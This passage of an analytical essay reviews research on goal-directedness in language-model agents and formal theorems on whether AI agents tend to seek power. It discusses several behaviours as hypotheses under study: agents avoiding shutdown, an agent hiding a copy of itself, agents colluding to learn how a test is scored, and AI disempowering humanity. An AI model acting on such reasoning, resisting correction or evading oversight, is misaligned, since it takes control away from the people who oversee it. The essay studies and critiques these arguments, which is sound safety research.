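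To measure bias, we also need to know the correct result. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can say about open-ended goals. For safety questions without fixed answers, they could measure only how much the answers varied, and they generally found more variation with longer reasoning. Even in software repair, a faulty test that rejects correct code would make a good agent appear biased.

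The critic also worries that an agent that hides its goal might behave well in every test, so that its only measured errors are accidents. The paper's researcher answered that an agent that consistently causes an unwanted result has a high bias. Both are right about different tests, because tests reveal the bias only if they include a situation where the agent acts on its hidden goal.

### Following a goal through a grid

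Poor results can reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of purpose. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Everitt and colleagues (2025) addressed this by measuring goal-directedness relative to the abilities a task requires. If two agents each complete 60 per cent of their deliveries, but one has the skills to complete 60 per cent and the other 90 per cent, the first makes fuller use of its abilities. Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness in language models differed measurably from performance and carried over from one task to another. This supports treating goal-directedness as a property of the model, but it doesn't show that the model pursues the same goal in different tasks.

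Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model could see the whole grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. It chose the optimal move less often as the grids got larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. We would expect this of an agent that responds to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

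In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in every run. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

In another version, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. A perfect maximiser that gave the key even a tiny positive value would take that route every time, while one that valued only the goal would have no reason to favour it. The result instead fits a maximiser that values the key a little and often makes mistakes, or a learned tendency to approach keys when one is in view, like the maze network's attraction to nearby cheese. To decide between these explanations,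 we could vary how far the model has to go out of its way to get the key. If the model gives the key a fixed value, we should be able to use that value to predict at what distance the model stops going for it, including in new grids.

Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some moves that look mistaken on the real grid may make sense on the model's own map. The classifiers could also recover plans of several moves. After the model reasoned, its activity contained less information about the map and longer plans, and more about the next move. These results are evidence that the model represents a goal and ways to reach it, but not that it assigns a value to every state.

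### Staying with a goal

The goal square stayed in view throughout these runs, so the model didn't have to remember it. Arghal and colleagues note that language models, including leading ones, do poorly in grids they can only partly see, where they often retrace their steps. In a long task, an agent may also gradually replace its original goal with another.

Comparing the results of separate attempts can't show whether an agent's goal drifts during an attempt. Suppose one agent picks a random goal at the start of each attempt and keeps it to the end, while another always starts with the right goal and loses it halfway through. Both may produce results with high variance, so to tell them apart we would have to follow each attempt from beginning to end, for example by offering the agent the same distraction early and late. The researcher who replied to the LessWrong post said the paper had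 not studied consistency within a single attempt. A commenter on the post doubted that the first kind of agent would be stable, because if it lost track of what it had been doing, it might pick a different goal the next day.

Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in the summer of 2025, and newer agents can complete much longer tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, compared with under four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023. An agent can't do this if random errors build up uncorrected. But it may manage by rereading its instructions and checking its work, without having a lasting goal of its own.

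Agents might also persist in an aim together. Suppose hundreds of agents taking a test exchange messages and then join in an unauthorised attempt to find out how it is scored. Their failure would be systematic rather than random. But because they were in contact, they wouldn't be hundreds of independent cases, and some might have joined only because others had. Their aim would also be tied to the test. However persistently they pursued it, they might do so only while they had a scored task, and take up a different aim when given a different task.

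## Which power-seeking results survive without the model?

The 2021 theorem is about agents that always follow the best policy for one fixed reward function. It doesn't directly apply to language-model agents, which vary from one attempt to the next and may pursue an aim only while a particular task lasts. One later paper drops the assumption that the agent chooses the best policy, and another replaces the discounted sum with any utility function over final outcomes.

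### Redirecting a decision rule

Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that the permutation-counting argument doesn't depend on optimality. It considers any rule that takes some parameters, such as a list of utilities, and gives the probability of each outcome. The rule is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to another set B if some permutation of the parameters makes B more likely than A whenever A was more likely than B before.

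If n permutations each redirect the rule, and no two of them produce the same setting, then every orbit contains at least n settings that favour B for each one that favours A. More possible exchanges therefore guarantee a stronger tendency, which the 2021 paper had left as an open question.

Suppose Pac-Man can end up in one of three ways: a ghost catches him at once, or he survives and eats either a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six permutations. The maximiser picks the outcome with the highest utility and the minimiser the one with the lowest. The soft maximiser chooses each outcome with a probability proportional to e^U, as Ortega and Braun's agent does with an even default and β = 1. The satisficer chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 3. Their chances of survival are:

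| Utility of being caught | Permutations | Maximiser | Minimiser | Soft maximiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 0% | almost 100% | 100% |

The first three rules favour survival in four permutations and death in two. The satisficer favours survival in two and is evenly split in the other four. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two thirds of the time, whatever the utilities.

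These rules all treat outcomes alike apart from their utilities. If such a rule gives the ghost a probability above one half, swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry gives the cherry a probability above one half. Swapping the ghost with the apple does the same for the apple. The two new settings must be different, because the cherry and the apple can't both have a probability above one half. So for every setting that favours death, at least two favour survival.

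The same argument applies to an agent that can't rank every pair of outcomes. Suppose each outcome has two scores with no exchange rate between them, and the agent chooses at random among the outcomes that no other outcome beats on both. If the pairs of scores are (3, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 0), the agent survives for certain when the ghost outcome has (0, 0), and half the time otherwise. So no permutation of the pairs makes death more likely than survival.

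These agents still have to be good at bringing about the outcome they choose. Turner and Tadepalli compare their random agent to someone who drives to a randomly chosen destination, rather than someone who turns the steering wheel at random. The theorem also doesn't cover the earlier agent that maximises at its first step but knows it will act randomly once in the room. That agent chooses between shutdown and a lottery over the three end states, so it gains nothing from having three of them.

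### What the agent has learned to reach

A rule can be retargetable over actions without being retargetable over outcomes. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer has five possible first moves, one of which is "down". If an agent chooses the move with the highest reward, any of the other four can take the place of "down", so at least four times as many reward settings favour one of them as favour "down". If "down" were the only move that kept the explorer alive, most settings would lead to death. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, and less useful to developers.

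If an agent chooses which screen to see after 1,000 steps, most reward functions over screens favour leaving the first room, because the game can show far more screens outside it than inside. But a learning algorithm has to find the way out before it can learn to leave for a reward. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards in this setting can get it to the rest of the game. An algorithm that explores better, and stays inside to collect a key worth 5 rather than leaving to get a sword worth 2, might leave if we swapped the two rewards.

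Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because they can train agents for a wider range of tasks. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow that each agent such an algorithm produces is easy to redirect. A company could use a retargetable algorithm to train an agent that reliably shuts down on request. The theorem would count the other agents the company could have made with different rewards.

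Limited knowledge also affects how much power an agent has, if we measure power by the policy that the agent would actually follow, as the 2021 paper's appendix does. In the earlier example from that appendix, the agent starts at a fork. The left branch leads to two end states that are easy to find, and the right branch to three, two of which require a rare action. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and γ = 1, the agent has this much power:

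| What the agent knows | At the fork | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The partly informed agent therefore gains power by going left, while the fully informed one gains more by going right. An agent can also gain power just by learning. Turner and colleagues give this definition but do not prove that agents with limited knowledge tend to seek power in this sense.

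### Turner's change of view

Turner once drew strong conclusions from the theorems, predicting in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world. Ngo disagreed online, arguing that thinking about optimal policies was misguided. An optimal policy for a realistic environment would need infinite computation, and Ngo compared such policies to a cheat sheet rather than skill at a task. The human with the greatest possible reproductive success would be born knowing arbitrarily large amounts of information, but we learn nothing from this about how people behave.

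Turner replied that it makes sense to start with a simplified model and then ask which differences from reality matter. He also argued that the conclusion about shutdown doesn't require a perfect agent, because for most goals we can think of something better to do than shut down, and a very capable agent should be able to as well.

This reply can work for agents that know only some of their options. In the earlier choice between shutdown and a room with three end states, with γ close to 1, an agent that has found only one of the end states avoids shutdown in half of the permutations. An agent that has found two avoids it in two thirds, and one that has found all three avoids it in three quarters. The agent doesn't need to be omniscient, and the tendency grows as it learns. But it still has to compare plans by their outcomes, and its possible goals have to include the permutations that we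 count.

Ngo's other objection was to this last step. The goals agents learn may be very different from the reward functions we could write down. For example, neural networks might learn rules of conduct easily and long-term planning with difficulty. A randomly initialised network trained on a random reward might also get stuck early and never form any goals. In that case, almost any reward could produce an agent that does well in training without seeking power.

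Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right, that he himself had been very wrong to disagree, and that this mistake had made his work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are interesting, but as results about utility functions that an agent might represent internally, defined over the concepts it uses to plan. The theorems may help predict the choices of an agent that plans with such a function, but they don't show that training will produce such an agent.

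### Any utility function over final outcomes

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) drops the discounted sum but keeps maximisation. He represents a choice as a finite tree of decisions and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes. The utility function can assign any numbers to these outcomes, so utility doesn't have to be a sum of values over time. The agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will go on doing so with the same utility function.

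To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the utility function at random. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no range of utilities, and give a probability of zero to agents that value every outcome equally. He then says that an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. He makes "wider" precise in four ways:

| The more powerful position offers | An agent with a random goal is |
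|---|---|
| every lottery that the other offers, and more | more likely to choose it |
| every lottery that the other offers, with room to improve on each in any direction | almost certain to choose it |
| a copy of the other's lotteries, with outcomes renamed | at least as likely to choose it |
| such a copy, with room to improve on each lottery in any direction | more likely to choose it |

As an example of the second row, suppose there are three outcomes. In one position, each has a probability of 1/3. In the other, the agent can raise any outcome it likes to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. If its utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, the first position is worth 0.5 and the second 0.625. The agent would accept up to a 20 per cent risk of the worst outcome to get into the second position. Any agent that doesn't value all three outcomes equally would accept some risk.

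Survival usually increases power in this sense if a surviving agent could always get the same lottery as if it were dead by doing nothing. Free information never reduces power, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts that some means are useful for most goals, but doesn't think seeking power is one of them. Tarsney quotes him as warning that if power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without cost, then its usefulness follows from the definition and is uninteresting. Tarsney grants that his first two results are elementary, but replies that they also show that agents may take risks to gain power, and that they cover more specific aims such as survival. This is a good reply as long as one position offers everything the other does, but Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely have this form, because almost every action rules something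 out.

The results also depend on what counts as an outcome. In the earlier lamp example, an agent that is on can light a green or a red lamp. If it can also leave the room dark, and only the final state of the lamp matters, then being on offers every outcome that being off does. If outcomes are whole histories, a dark room after switching on is different from a dark room after switching off, so neither option offers all the outcomes of the other. We can still compare them by renaming outcomes, but then we have to count histories, which raises the same difficulties as it did for the 2021 theorems.

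### When positions can't be ranked

We might hope for a measure of power that ranks every pair of positions and predicts which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Tarsney proves that no such measure exists unless we know more about how the agent's goals arise. With four outcomes, his proof compares two positions. In the first, the agent removes one outcome and the other three become equally likely. In the second, it raises one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and the other three get 1/6 each. Two kinds of agent value these positions differently:

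| Utilities of the four outcomes | Remove one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants to make the one good outcome more likely. We can't work out which kind of agent is more common by treating all outcomes alike, so to predict the choice we would have to know something about the process that produced the agent's goals.

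An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No maximiser could be in a better position, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Suppose the hard-to-please agent, which gets 0.33 by removing one outcome, could instead take a gamble. Winning would let it bring about any outcome it chooses with 95 per cent probability, and losing would leave it with 0. It should gamble if its chance of winning is above about 35 per cent. The easy-to-please agent has no reason to gamble, because it already gets 1 by removing the bad outcome.

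Tarsney concludes that his results are most informative about agents with superhuman abilities and a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less informative about agents in a world where many parties have power and seeking more of it is dangerous. The results also don't show that one agent's power comes at another's expense. For example, if friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anything the others suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Tarsney thinks one agent's power does come at least partly at another's expense when they want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves the formal question open.

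An agent might also dislike seeking power in itself. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about its preferences, it is as likely to enjoy seeking power as to dislike it, so it might still be more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. It is hard to assume such ignorance about systems that developers train to behave in certain ways.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that arguments about power-seeking often run together:

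1. Some things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them.
3. These agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because agents have several goals. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A defender can reply that a utility function includes all of an agent's goals, including moral ones. But the same reply limits what follows from Tarsney's results. If outcomes include how the agent got its money, every outcome of robbing the bank includes a robbery. The robber then can't reach every outcome that an honest person can, so robbery doesn't increase power in the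 simplest sense.

The third claim is stronger still. Most people want to be paid, but few rob banks and very few want to rule the world. For an AI to accept the disempowerment of humanity, it would have to give that harm too little weight, or value something else enough to outweigh it. Thorstad doubts that the usual examples of misdirected training support such an extreme claim, since many involve very simple systems. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research if its sole aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

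Turner's thesis gives the standard reply that an AI may know what we want without acting on it. A system can explain why giving people tumours is wrong whether or not that reason would influence its plans. An answer about a hypothetical case is also weak evidence about behaviour, since the models that Zhou and Ackerman tested didn't work harder for outcomes they said they preferred. This reply weakens the evidence that such systems are safe, but we still lack an argument that they would go to catastrophic lengths.

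Thorstad also objects that the 2021 theorems support a different claim, that agents will resist being shut down. Such resistance matters if an agent is already trying to disempower people and they want to stop it, but it doesn't show that the agent will try to disempower them. The best reply is that disempowering people could be a way to avoid shutdown. Thorstad grants that this would support the third claim if the agent thought it had to disempower humanity completely. An agent that could protect itself in a more modest way, such as by hiding a copy of itself, might have no reason to go further.

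According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering people could close some options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. A bias towards keeping options open is also different from a bias towards making them as secure as possible. An agent with near-absolute power could still let people live and interact with them when it wanted to, but it would lose the outcomes in which people run their own affairs. Whether it gained by taking control would again depend on its goals.

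### Goals that end with the task

An agent may also want power only for as long as its current goal lasts. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay sceptical of two well-known stories about how AI might seize control, accepts that agents built from language models will probably pursue goals, such as helping the user who wrote the prompt, and find ways around obstacles. But it argues that both stories also require the agent to have preferences about outcomes beyond the current training episode, to keep those preferences across contexts, and to plan to bring those outcomes about.

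Whether an agent benefits from acquiring resources can depend heavily on the length of its task. Suppose an agent produces 1 unit of something it values per step, but could instead spend six steps acquiring resources that would double its output. With ten steps left, it would produce 8 units if it acquired the resources and 10 if it didn't. With 100 steps left, it would produce 188 units if it acquired them and 100 if it didn't. An agent that cares only about a ten-step task therefore leaves the resources alone, even if it maximises perfectly. But a goal that depends on context can still favour power if the task is long enough or the agent can prolong it.

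Some researchers expect training to produce long-term goals because "bring about X" is simpler for a network to learn than "bring about X, but only during this task". The essay attributes an argument like this to the AI researcher Evan Hubinger and describes his defence of it as cursory. It is hard to say which goal is simpler without knowing how a network represents time and context. A network whose training tasks all end quickly may never need to represent anything beyond them.

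### What training does to the count

Thorstad's example of the old lady also applies to trained agents. We learn little about what such an agent will do by permuting its values unless its training could easily have given it one of the other permutations.

In a partial reply, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings in training would produce agents with different internal goals, just as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. The permutations would then apply to choices that developers could really make. But developers don't choose rewards at random, so we also need to know how often and in what way training goes wrong.

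The choice between shutdown and three end states, with γ close to 1, shows how the two questions are related. Suppose training makes shutdown the most valuable state in 90 per cent of cases, as intended, and leaves the four values in random order in the rest. The agent then avoids shutdown with a probability of 10% × 3/4 = 7.5 per cent. With 999 end states instead of three, the probability would rise only to about 10 per cent. Counting end states gives the chance that the agent avoids shutdown when training fails completely, but not how often training fails. The small rise supports Thorstad's point that adding bad options does little to make an agent choose one. But his point may not be reassuring, because a 10 per cent risk could be unacceptable if avoiding shutdown led to a catastrophe.

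We could also count only the permutations that agree with what the agent did in training. Suppose the agent has learned to prefer shutdown to one of the three end states but has never seen the other two. That leaves 12 of the 24 permutations, and the agent avoids shutdown in half of them. With ten unseen end states instead of two, it would avoid shutdown in five sixths of the remaining permutations. This calculation assumes that training doesn't affect how the agent ranks states it hasn't seen. An agent that has learned a general rule, such as "shut down when asked", might rank shutdown above all of them.

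*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) also extends the theorems to trained agents. Thorstad counts it among the results that build on the 2021 model. Tarsney says the paper still assumes that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, or that developers have trained it to do so.

### Which result needs which assumption

The table covers the results as their papers state them. A result that doesn't need one of these assumptions may still need others, such as a list of outcomes whose values we can permute.

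| Assumption | Results that need it | Results that don't |
|---|---|---|
| One scale ranks everything | Benson-Tilsen and Soares; Turner and colleagues; Tarsney | Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem |
| The scale attaches to states | Benson-Tilsen and Soares (final states only); Turner and colleagues | Tarsney and Turner and Tadepalli, though the choice of outcomes affects what follows |
| Values add over time | Turner and colleagues | Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who add over regions instead; Tarsney; Turner and Tadepalli |
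| The discount is constant | Turner and colleagues, for γ below 1 | Turner and colleagues' results on average reward; Benson-Tilsen and Soares; Tarsney; Turner and Tadepalli |
| The agent maximises | Benson-Tilsen and Soares; Turner and colleagues; Tarsney | Turner and Tadepalli, if the rule is retargetable |
| The function stays fixed across contexts | Benson-Tilsen and Soares; Turner and colleagues; Tarsney | Turner and Tadepalli, if permuting the parameters still redirects the agent's behaviour as a whole |
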